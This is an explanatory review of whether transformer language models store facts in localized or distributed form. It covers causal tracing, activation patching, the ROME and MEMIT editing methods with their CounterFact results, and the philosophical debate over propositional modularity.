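# Is factual recall in transformers distributed or localized, and can stored facts be told apart?

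## How a transformer answers a factual question, and what "localized" can mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and computes, for every word or piece of a word in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The model learns facts through training, which adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a large body of text. Afterwards it will complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". Researchers call this process factual recall, and they disagree about whether the information behind such an answer is in one identifiable part of the weights or spread through the network, mixed up with whatever else the model has learned. Most of the evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal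 mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### One prompt, step by step

The models in these experiments are transformers, the design used in almost all current language models. The Merkel prompt comes from *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026).

The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A rare name may need several: Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the case of Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". For each token the model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers that serves as the token's starting description. These vectors pass through a stack of layers: 48 in the largest version of GPT-2, 28 in GPT-J, 32 in the newer Llama 3.1 8B. Each layer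 has an attention part and an MLP part (for "multi-layer perceptron"), and each part adds its output to the vector at every position. If x(ℓ) is the vector at one position after layer ℓ, then

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where a is what attention adds and m what the MLP layer adds. This running vector is the residual stream. Since the layers only ever add to it, its final value is the starting vector plus every update that any layer has made at that position. The sum is convenient for research, because one can ask what each part contributed. It also gives an early reason to expect trouble in locating a fact, since an answer may be the total of many small additions.

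The two parts of a layer do different work. Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, and each head, at each position, computes a set of weights over that position and the earlier ones and brings in a mixture of their vectors according to those weights. Later positions are out of reach. The MLP layer works on each position by itself:

m = W₂ σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂

Here z is the vector that the MLP layer receives. The first matrix, W₁, turns it into a much longer vector with one number for each neuron. The function σ typically shrinks the negative numbers or sets them to zero, and W₂ turns the result back into a vector of the original length. Each neuron therefore responds to some pattern in the stream and adds a fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the strength of its response. This is why many researchers describe MLP layers as key-value memories, in which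 the pattern is the key and the added vector is the value.

After the last layer, the model scores the vector at the final position, the one for "is", against every token in the vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. "German" gets the highest probability.

In "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is", the vector at "is" contains nothing about Merkel at first, so attention has to bring any information about her to that position. Word order also matters, because a position can draw only on what precedes it. The vector at the end of her name can't reflect the words "mother tongue", which come later, so any facts the layers add there don't depend on the question.

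### The three-stage account of recall

Most studies assume roughly the same account of how a model gets from the name to the answer, which Hochman and colleagues restate in three stages. Early attention layers gather information from the name's tokens at its last token, the only one that can draw on all the others. Early and middle MLP layers then add attributes of the person to the vector at that token. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt, where information about the relation has already arrived, extracts the requested attribute and writes it into the stream there.

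The second stage has the most direct support. Geva and colleagues read the vector at a name's last token as if it were already the model's output and listed the fifty highest-scoring tokens. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the list from a middle-to-late layer of GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". They then counted how many of the fifty also occur in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share was close to 50% in the upper layers, whereas the averaged starting vectors of the name's tokens gave only about 4% in GPT-2. Setting the output of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero lowered the share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. However, the score only measures whether words are associated with the subject, and an association between "football" and "Joe Montana" is not yet a fact about him. Geva and colleagues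 also concede that this way of reading tokens from a vector is approximate, especially in early layers.

For the last stage, they blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name, a few layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words cut it by 35 to 45%, in earlier layers, which fits the idea that information about the relation reaches the end of the prompt first. In 68.2% of queries, at least one attention update at the final position had the answer as its top token, although the same answer had ranked around thousandth on average in the vector at the name. Attention therefore often selects the answer from the information at the name, but it may also store some facts itself. In about 30% of these extractions in GPT-2 (39% in GPT-J), some attention head had the link from subject to attribute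 in its own weights, so the MLP layers are not the only places where facts might be stored.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) identified heads that draw mainly on the relation words and favour much the same answers whoever the subject is. In the Merkel prompt, such a head would raise the scores of "German" and other languages. Feeding these heads information from a different prompt did not reduce performance on average, although preliminary results suggested that heads in larger models depend more on the subject. Part of what favours a correct answer may therefore not depend on the particular fact.

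In recent models, the processing needed at the name usually finishes in the early layers. Hochman and colleagues froze the vector at the name from a given layer onward and looked for the earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the correct answer. That layer averaged 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B, though for some facts it was as late as layer 20.

### Facts as triples, and the patching experiment

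To run such experiments on thousands of cases, researchers need a uniform definition of a fact. They usually use a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Angela Merkel, mother tongue, German). The prompt contains the subject and relation, and the object is the expected completion. A triple has a direction. When Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, changed the city a model gives for the Space Needle, changing the landmark it gives for Seattle took a second edit. Under this definition these are two facts, though people would ordinarily consider them one.

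The same work introduced CounterFact, the dataset that most later studies use. It has 21,919 records, drawn from an existing collection of paraphrased prompts and from the database Wikidata. Each record contains a false statement to edit into the model, such as that the headquarters of Gazi University are in Glasgow rather than Ankara. Each record also has two rewordings of the prompt, to test whether the edit carries over to other phrasings, and ten prompts about neighbours, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, whose headquarters are also in Ankara and for which the model's answer should not change. The neighbours make the dataset useful here because they test whether one fact can change while similar ones do not. Researchers usually keep only the prompts that their model already completes correctly, often with a single token. The results therefore apply to short, well-learned answers and are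 weaker evidence about half-known facts or knowledge that does not fit a triple.

Activation patching is the standard tool for finding out which internal vectors matter. It takes three runs, which Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call clean, corrupted and patched. In the clean run, the model processes the Merkel prompt while the experimenter saves its internal vectors. In the corrupted run, it processes a prompt that lacks the crucial information, say "The mother tongue of Bill Gates is", and gives "English". The patched run repeats the Gates prompt, but the experimenter overwrites one vector with its saved counterpart from the Merkel run. The patching effect is the probability of "German" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. If the effect is large, that vector was enough to restore the answer. Repeating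 the patched run for every layer and position maps where such vectors occur.

Patching results depend on how the prompt is corrupted. An experimenter can swap the name for another or, as in causal tracing, add random noise to the vectors of its tokens. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods on factual recall in GPT-2 XL. With noise, restoring MLP outputs at the name's last token produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped names the peak hardly stood out, and the noise peak was two to five times as high. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states unlike any that ordinary text produces, but they don't call the noise results illusory. Patching tests whether a vector suffices to restore the answer, while blocking tests whether the answer suffers without some part of the computation. If the model has two routes to "German", restoring a part of one route can be enough to recover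 the answer even though blocking that part does little harm.

### Storing, carrying and changing

"Where is the fact?" can mean which weights store it, which internal vectors carry it during a run, or where an intervention can change the model's output. Much of the dispute comes from confusing these three questions.

Whatever the model retains about Merkel between prompts must be in its weights, because vectors exist only while the model processes a particular text. Suppose that patching the vector at "Merkel" after layer 15 restores "German". That vector is the sum of a starting vector and thirty updates, two from each layer, so the experiment shows that the answer is available by then but not which update supplied it. Changing the answer doesn't show where it was stored either, because later layers write into the same stream as earlier ones. An editor could alter the weights of layer 20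 so that they push strongly towards "French" whenever Merkel's vector comes through. This would change the output without changing the weights that supplied "German".

Meng and colleagues treat vectors and weights separately. They trace first, then edit weights with their own method, ROME, and take the success of the edits as support for a claim about storage. This last step is contested. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing results give almost no indication of which layer is best to edit, and Barez and colleagues draw the general lesson that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour.

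Researchers still disagree about where facts are stored. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) treats studies that decode and edit facts as strong evidence that MLP layers store facts. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) argues that storage depends at least partly on the format of the task. If so, the model may use different weights for the same fact when a user asks for it in a different way. Both positions can be true if those weights all lie in MLP layers, so locating facts in these layers doesn't establish whether a fact always uses the same weights.

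### Four senses of "localized"

"Localized" is ambiguous even when we distinguish between storing, carrying and changing a fact. Hase and colleagues sort earlier work by whether researchers looked for layers, neurons or directions. That gives three senses of the word, and we need a fourth to describe the dispute.

A fact may be localized to a layer or a short run of layers. Meng and colleagues use this sense when they place factual associations in middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. This location is coarse, because one MLP layer has thousands of neurons and is involved in recalling many facts.

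A much stronger claim is that a few neurons suffice. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) reports "entity cells", single MLP neurons that respond to one person or thing across differently worded prompts. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, suppressing such a cell erased recall about its entity and left recall about other entities intact, though the causal evidence varied between model families. Suppressing a Merkel cell would disrupt recall of her mother tongue, profession and birthplace together, so the finding, if it holds up, localizes a subject rather than an individual triple.

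In the third sense, a fact, or the attribute it supplies, corresponds to a direction in activation space, the space of all the values that a vector in the model can take. Unlike in the neuron sense, two items can use the same neurons and still be separable. Suppose one item raises the activity of two neurons equally, and another raises the activity of one and lowers that of the other by the same amount. The sum of the two activities then depends only on the first item and their difference only on the second, so an experimenter can read or adjust either item without affecting the other. When a model represents more items than it has neurons, which researchers call superposition, the patterns can no longer be perfectly independent and the separation becomes approximate.

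Finally, "localized" sometimes means only that one fact, such as Merkel's mother tongue, can be changed without changing any others. This is a claim about the effect of an intervention, and it can be true even if the fact is not localized in any of the other three senses. A computer may scatter a file across a disk in hundreds of fragments, mixed with parts of other files, and the user can still delete only that file because an index records which fragments belong to it. The comparison is imperfect because each fragment belongs to one file, whereas a weight in a network normally serves many facts. Experiments must determine whether anything in a transformer does the job of the index. An exact location also does not guarantee that a fact can be changed alone. If all the facts about Merkel depend on a single neuron, the entity cell, then locating that neuron does not help change just one of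 them.

There are three main views on how networks store facts. The first is that each fact has a place in the network that experiments can find and edit. The second, which goes back to a 1990 argument by the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon, is that a network which holds all its information in the same weights contains no separate state for each fact. The third is that facts can have separate effects even though their storage is spread out and shared. The views differ on four questions: whether tracing a fact shows where to edit it, whether looking it up takes a few neurons or many, whether the model can reach it by several routes, and whether one stored fact can be active while another is idle.

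## The view that each fact is stored at a place that can be found

The best-known version of this view comes from Meng and colleagues. They proposed that a middle MLP layer takes in a vector identifying a subject and outputs a vector carrying what the model has memorized about it. The outputs of several such layers add up at the subject's last token, as in the three-stage account. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any fact equally well, because earlier work had found that changing the order of a transformer's layers made little difference to its behaviour. They therefore claim that the middle MLP layers work like a memory that researchers can read and rewrite, but not that a particular fact, such as Merkel's mother tongue, has its own layer.

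### The MLP layer as a memory

Earlier, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) compared MLP layers to a memory. It noted that these layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters and that their role was still underexplored. The formula for an MLP layer is almost the same as that of an earlier type of network with an explicit memory. In this reading, the first matrix holds the neurons' keys and the second holds their values.

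A similarity between formulas is weak evidence of what a trained network does, so they examined which text activates the keys. They took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each neuron, they retrieved the 25 passages of training text that activated it most strongly. Graduate students searched these passages for patterns and found at least one for every neuron, with an average of 3.6. For example, a neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows.

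The evidence about values was weaker. For each neuron, Geva and colleagues took the passage that activated it most and checked whether the neuron's value, read as a prediction of the next token, matched the word that followed. In the lower ten layers the two almost never matched. In higher layers they matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance but still a small minority.

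These patterns are phrases and topics, and none of the published examples is a fact about a named subject. A single neuron also usually did not determine a layer's output. A typical passage activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every neuron in it. Meng and colleagues still treat the layer as a memory, but they use the whole list of neuron activations as the key and the layer's whole output as the value.

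In theory, such a memory could store a great many facts. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) proves that the number of associations an MLP can store grows almost in proportion to its number of parameters, and small trained networks behaved as predicted. However, the result does not show how a language model uses this capacity.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for the stored fact with causal tracing, the noise-based form of activation patching. In the Merkel prompt, they added noise to her name with a spread three times that of ordinary token vectors. The other words stay intact, so the answer should still be a language, but it is no longer clear whose. The patched run keeps the noise but restores one vector, at token i and layer ℓ, to its clean value.

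If o is the correct answer, the two quantities of interest are

total effect = P(o, clean) − P(o, noise)

indirect effect of (i, ℓ) = P(o, noise with the clean vector at i, ℓ) − P(o, noise)

The total effect is the damage done by the noise. The indirect effect is the part of the damage that one clean vector repairs.

They ran this on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly, with ten samples of noise for each. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0%, and noise lowered this by 18.6 percentage points, the total effect. Restoring vectors in two places recovered much of the lost probability. One was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, where the model has nearly produced its answer. The other, which nobody had reported before, was at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring that token's vector after layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average,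 nearly half of the total effect.

They restored the outputs of MLP layers and of attention separately to find out which components were responsible. Restoring a single output did almost nothing, so they restored ten consecutive layers at a time. At the subject's last token, the best group of ten MLP outputs recovered 6.6 points, and the best group of ten attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

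To test whether the model needs the MLP layers at the name, Meng and colleagues froze the MLP outputs there at their noisy values and then restored clean vectors as before. Clean vectors in the lowest layers lost their effect, which means they had helped only because later MLP layers could process them. Clean vectors in higher layers worked almost as well as without the freezing, presumably because they already included the MLP layers' contribution. Freezing attention produced no such pattern. This is better evidence for the MLP layers than the restoration results alone, since it shows that one route to the answer depends on them.

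Larger and smaller GPT-style models gave similar maps, but they peaked in different layers. In the two largest, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, early attention at the name had a clearer effect, and Meng and colleagues allow that attention may store more of the facts in these models.

The MLP peak is centred on layer 17, but it was measured with a ten-layer window, so it reflects the combined effect of layers 13 to 22, about a fifth of the network. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that a combined effect can be much larger than the effects of single layers in LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. No single MLP layer had an effect above roughly 0.03, but restoring MLP layers 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781, and adding the attention part of layer 0 raised it to 0.943. The separate effects of the eight MLP layers would add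 up to at most about 0.24, less than a third of their combined effect, and there is no obvious way to assign each layer its share. The combined effect may be larger partly because a small push towards the right answer hardly changes its probability until the push is strong enough to overtake the alternatives.

Facts also differ in ways the averages don't show. When Meng and colleagues chose the most helpful run of MLP layers separately for each prompt, the average probability of the correct answer was 23.6%, compared with 15.0% at the best fixed position. Some of this gap is an artefact, because picking the highest of many noisy measurements always inflates the result, but prompts also differ in which words matter most. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the decisive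 token was "Madame", which suggests the model may have guessed a French city from her title without recalling anything about her. In a prompt about which instrument someone plays, no part of the name stood out, and the model seemed to rely on the word "performing".

Tracing the same fact with different prompts can point to different layers. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for such experiments, traced the location of the Eiffel Tower with three prompts. The effect peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and last prompts are identical up to "Tower", so the model's clean vectors at the name must be identical too. If the peaks are at the name, the difference between layers 16 and 20 must come from the random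 noise or from what the model does with the vectors afterwards, not from a different lookup.

### Rank-One Model Editing

Tracing works on the vectors of a single run, but the localist claim is about weights. Meng and colleagues therefore built an editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), to test whether they could write a new fact into one MLP layer.

ROME treats the layer's second matrix, called W₂ earlier and W here, as a linear memory that turns each key k into its value v, so that Wk ≈ v. Kowshik and Feucht (2024), in *Factual Association*, explain how one matrix can do this for many pairs. W is a sum of matrices, one per pair, each made by multiplying the value, written as a column, by the key, written as a row. If the keys all have length one and are at right angles to each other, multiplying W by any key returns exactly its value, because the other terms are zero. If the keys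 are not at right angles, the result also includes some of the other values. Every pair is spread across the entries of the whole matrix, so even on the localist account a fact has no place of its own within the layer.

The aim of an edit is to attach a new value v* to the key k* while disturbing everything else as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the existing keys and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that

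WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W' should also fit the old pairs as well as possible, but under the condition that W'k* = v*. The standard way of minimizing an error under such a condition, the method of Lagrange multipliers, introduces an unknown vector Λ and gives

W'KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes V, so the editor doesn't need to know any of the stored values. With C = KKᵀ, what remains is (W' − W)C = Λk*ᵀ, or

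W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

Applying both sides to k* and setting the result equal to v* gives the missing vector:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The numerator is the gap between the output the editor wants and the layer's current output. The denominator is a single number that scales the update to close that gap exactly. The update is a column times a row, or a rank-one matrix, so for any input it can only add some multiple of Λ to the layer's output.

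The row (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ determines how large that multiple is. C records which neurons tend to be active, and which tend to be active together, in ordinary text. Meng and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Multiplying k* by the inverse of C reduces the edit's effect on activity that many inputs share. Suppose there are just two neurons, the first much more active than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and k* = (1, 1). An input that activates only the first neuron then receives a fifth of the change, and one that activates only the second receives four fifths, whereas each would receive half without C.

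To change Merkel's mother tongue to French, the editor still has to choose k* and v*. To get k*, the editor runs the model on her name with several short random texts before it, one at a time, and averages the neuron activations at the last token of her name. To get v*, the editor searches for an output vector that makes "French" likely after the mother-tongue prompt but leaves the predictions after "Angela Merkel is a" mostly unchanged. The weights stay fixed during this search. The editor then uses the formula to write the pair into W.

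The key contains only the subject, because the relation comes later in the prompt or gets averaged out. The new value therefore replaces everything the layer outputs for Merkel, including anything it contributes about her career. The second condition in the search is meant to limit this damage. Each key in ROME's memory thus identifies a person, and a single triple is only part of the value stored under that key.

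Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, using 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. An edit succeeds if the new answer becomes more probable than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, the true answer should remain more probable.

| Model and edit | New answer ahead | Ahead in rewordings | Neighbours keep true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
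| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3% | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |

Fine-tuning means further training on the new statement, and the constrained version limits how far any weight may move. Plain fine-tuning damaged most of the neighbouring facts, and the constrained version often failed on rewordings. ROME did well on both. In GPT-2 XL, it made the new answer more probable than the true one by 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and by 62.7 on rewordings. The edits also affected free text. For example, after an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that Loch Lomond was nearby.

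They also tried ROME at other layers and tokens of GPT-2 XL. It worked best at the subject's last token, and edits carried over best to reworded prompts around layer 18, within the range of layers identified by causal tracing.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended ROME in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. Their method, MEMIT, spreads each change over several MLP layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT also relaxes ROME's exact condition, W'k* = v*, to a least-squares fit, so it can insert many pairs at once. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the original in 98.9% of cases, and in 88.6% when the prompt was reworded. It kept the true answer for neighbouring subjects in 73.7% of cases. ROME had begun to deteriorate at 32 edits.

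### From a successful edit to a stored fact

Localists infer from two findings that a fact is stored in the weights at a particular site. Tracing finds a site whose clean outputs restore the right answer when the input is corrupted. Changing the weights at that site changes the answer, even when the prompt is reworded, and mostly leaves similar facts unchanged.

The first gap is between the site that tracing finds and the layer that ROME edits. Tracing points to a block of layers, based on an average over many facts, while ROME changes one layer to edit one fact. If any middle layer can hold any fact, as Meng and colleagues conjecture, a successful edit at layer 18 shows only that this layer can hold the new fact. The old fact could have been stored in layer 14 or spread over the whole block.

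A more serious problem with treating the edit as a test of the memory hypothesis is that the derivation doesn't require W to be a memory. Any matrix fits its "stored" pairs perfectly if V is defined as whatever the matrix outputs for the keys in K, and the formula will then make it return v* for k*. The search has already selected v* because it produces the new answer, so some success on the edited prompt is close to guaranteed, regardless of where the model stored the original fact.

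ROME's results on rewordings and neighbours are more informative. Meng and colleagues write on their project page that "Knowing differs from saying", since someone who knows a fact can use it in other contexts, unlike someone who has learned a sentence by rote. The results on rewordings show that Merkel's name produces much the same key in different sentences and that later layers can use what the edited layer adds. The results on neighbours show that similar subjects have keys different enough to tell apart. Both are discoveries about how the model organizes its information, but they would also hold if the edited layer had contributed nothing about Merkel's mother tongue before the edit.

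Closing this gap would require testing whether removing something at the site erases the fact, and whether edits fail at sites that tracing does not pick out. The evidence on the second point counts against this view, since Hase and colleagues found that tracing results are almost no help in predicting which layer is best to edit.

It is also unclear whether ROME changes the fact or only what the model says after a certain name. *But is it really in Rome*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an edit that changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. The edited model answered "English" when the prompt contained her name, but still answered "French" when the prompt called her the lead actress of "The Earrings of Madame de". An edit to "cheese" likewise had no effect on "fromage", though it sometimes affected "cheddar" and other cheeses. These were informal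 tests, mostly on GPT-2, and according to the post the results vary with the prompt. A localist could reply that the model may work out who the actress is only after the edited layer, in which case the new weights never receive her key. That would explain the failure, but it would also mean that the model can get her mother tongue from somewhere other than the edited layer.

### What its defenders still hold

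Meng (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Memory in Large Transformer Language Models*, still describes factual recall as "a sparse, localizable computation in the MLP weights" of the GPT models he studied. The site at the subject's last token has the best support from later work. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found this site in all four models it traced, and switching off MLP layers pointed to the same range of layers. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) studied models that take spoken input. It found the largest MLP effects in the middle layers of the language part and interprets them as support for key-value memories. But it also concludes that the audio part has a role and that factual knowledge is distributed across both parts.

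Some papers also support reading MLP layers neuron by neuron. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares this approach with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that researchers train to break a model's activations into more interpretable parts, and, as its title indicates, finds little difference in interpretability. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* goes further with its entity cells.

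The claim that a fact is stored in a single layer has held up less well. MEMIT had already replaced the single layer with a run of layers in 2022, and *KnowledgeDebugger* concludes that causal tracing may be unsuitable for narrowing knowledge down to one layer. Some recent work instead looks for smaller units inside a layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and only a few of them process any given token. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) tested whether the effect of restoring such a layer comes from one expert or from the whole active group. In Qwen3-30B, tracing selected layer 44, and one of its experts repeatedly helped restore the right answer on new prompts, more than other active experts in the same layer did. Such an expert is much smaller than a layer, but because it recurs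 across many prompts, it can't be the place of just one fact.

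## The view that a network has no separate state for each fact

The opposite view is older than transformers. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that a network can store many facts without having a separate state for any of them. At the time, connectionism, which tried to explain the mind with neural networks, was competing with theories that treated thinking as the manipulation of sentence-like symbols. They argued that if human memory works like networks of a certain kind, people have no beliefs.

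Philosophers call this conclusion eliminativism about belief. If it is right, beliefs no more exist than phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things give off. However, a new theory doesn't always eliminate what the old one described. Copernicus showed that earlier astronomers were badly wrong about the planets, but not that their planets didn't exist. When physicists explained heat as the motion of molecules, they kept temperature as the molecules' average energy but dropped caloric, the fluid that heat supposedly consisted of, because nothing in the new theory was enough like it. Ramsey and colleagues admit that there is no general rule for telling such cases apart. To argue that beliefs are like caloric, they have to show that the networks contain nothing with the features people ordinarily take beliefs to have.

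### Propositional modularity

Ramsey and colleagues use the term "propositional modularity" for the idea that beliefs are functionally discrete, have meanings, and help to cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. They don't define "functionally discrete" in a sentence, but their examples make its meaning fairly clear.

Ramsey and colleagues describe Henry, who wakes from a nap having completely forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but nothing else. This may be unlikely, but everyone understands it, so people must think of beliefs as things a person can gain or lose one at a time. Ramsey and colleagues accept that beliefs depend on one another in some ways. Someone who knew nothing about cars or refrigerators could not acquire this belief, and when Henry learns where the keys are, he may also conclude that they aren't in his jacket. But he may not draw that conclusion,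 and he could even believe that the keys are in the refrigerator and still search the bedroom.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds a qualification. In her version, when Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something and that nobody can reach him by phone. These count as different beliefs, so he has lost several at once. A fair test of separate storage therefore has to allow for changes in whatever a fact directly implies. If an edit changes Angela Merkel's mother tongue to French, a model that also stops describing her as a native German speaker has not failed the test.

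The other example is about causes. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he stayed at the village hotel overnight and returned by the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has shut for the season and that the train no longer runs. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and people normally assume that one of these answers is correct. Clouseau may have known for months that the hotel was closed without using that belief in this inference.

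Desires can be idle in the same way. Alice wants to send some e-mail and to talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. She may have gone only because she wanted to talk to her assistant, but without that desire she might have gone anyway to send e-mail. Testing whether the result would have been different without a particular state is therefore not enough to show whether that state caused it, because another state might have produced the same result. Experimenters face the same problem when a model has two routes to an answer.

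Beliefs also enter into generalizations because of what they are about. For example, people who see a dog nearby typically come to believe that there is a dog nearby. Philosophers call a description projectable if it can support generalizations like this, which hold for new cases as well as observed ones. "Believes that dogs have fur" would be projectable if the people it describes had something in common that psychology could study, however much they differed otherwise.

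Most earlier models of memory had all of these features. In the psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian's semantic networks, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. A modeller can delete one node without changing the rest. A search may also end without activating the node for "Cats have paws", so the modeller can tell which propositions the search used.

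### Network A and Network B

For contrast, Ramsey and colleagues trained a small network to classify sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish as true or false. Network A has sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The first eight inputs encode the animal and the other eight encode what the proposition attributes to it:

| Proposition | Animal | Attribute | Correct answer |
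|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | 11000011 | 00001111 | true |
| Dogs have fins | 11000011 | 00001100 | false |
| Cats have fur | 11001100 | 00001111 | true |
| Fish have fleas | 11110000 | 00111111 | false |
| Fish have eggs (Network B only) | 11110000 | 11001000 | true |

In a standard network of this type, the calculation is

h = s(Wx + b)

y = s(v · h + c)

where x is the list of sixteen inputs, h holds the activations of the four hidden units, y is the output, and s squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. This is close to the formula for an MLP layer in a transformer. Network A has 64 weights between the inputs and the hidden units, four weights between the hidden units and the output, and five biases, which are constants that each unit adds to its input. That makes 73 adjustable numbers. The training procedure, backpropagation, adjusted them until the output was above 0.9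 for each of the ten true propositions and below 0.1 for each of the six false ones.

Ramsey and colleagues accept that the trained network has stored information about all sixteen propositions, but they deny that any part or state of the network represents just one. The information about each proposition is spread across many weights, each of which helps to encode many other propositions. They conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information about one proposition helped to produce the answer to another.

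The input codes allow a partial check of this. A weight has no effect when its input is 0. "Dogs have fur" activates eight of the sixteen inputs, so half of the 64 weights in the first layer are idle when the network classifies it. But propositions don't have separate sets of active weights. Every input that is on for "Dogs have fins" is also on for "Dogs have fur", so all the weights that make the network reject the first are also active when it accepts the second.

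Network B had the same training as Network A, plus one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, a modeller could find an added proposition by comparing the old and new versions and locating the extra node. The differences between Networks A and B are many and widespread, and Ramsey and colleagues find none that corresponds to the new proposition.

A widespread difference between two separately trained networks is poor evidence about how much of a network has to change to add one proposition, because even two networks trained on the same sixteen propositions can end up with very different weights if training starts from different random values. A more informative test would start with the trained Network A and look for the smallest change that adds "Fish have eggs" and preserves the other answers. ROME makes roughly this kind of change to a transformer.

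Ramsey and colleagues also use the comparison to make a broader claim. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, as would countless others trained on a few more or a few less propositions. They argue that these networks share no feature that connectionist theory can describe and that would support generalizations. They call the group "a chaotically disjunctive set", and credit the philosopher Jerry Fodor with suggesting the point. If people's memories were like this, those who believe that dogs have fur would have no more in common psychologically than the members of an arbitrary list. However, two networks can't establish such a broad claim. Networks with very different weights might still arrange their activations in similar ways, which a weight-by-weight comparison would miss.

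Egan sets out the argument in four steps. First, the network has no discrete, identifiable part that represents a single proposition. Second, the representation of a particular proposition therefore can't be said to cause anything in the network. Third, folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires, requires particular beliefs to have effects. Fourth, if the best models of human thought are networks like these, folk psychology is therefore false. Egan and other critics attack the inference from the first step to the second.

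### Three requirements for a separate state

The contrast with semantic networks gives three requirements that a system must meet if it has a separate state for each fact:

1. A fact can be gained or lost alone, apart from changes in what it directly implies.
2. A fact can be active in one episode and idle in another, although the system stores it throughout.
3. Systems that store the same fact share something, beyond giving the same answers, that a science could generalize over.

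None of these requirements is about where a fact is stored. A fact could meet all three even if its storage were scattered across a network, provided the scattered parts worked as a unit. Conversely, finding the layer that supplies a fact does not show that the fact meets any of the requirements.

A system can also meet one requirement without meeting the others. Suppose an editing method changes what a model gives as Merkel's mother tongue, and nothing else, by making tiny adjustments to a million weights that cancel out for every other fact. This fact can then be changed alone, but if all those weights contribute to every answer the model gives, it is unclear what it would mean for the fact to be idle. Successful editing is therefore evidence about the first requirement only.

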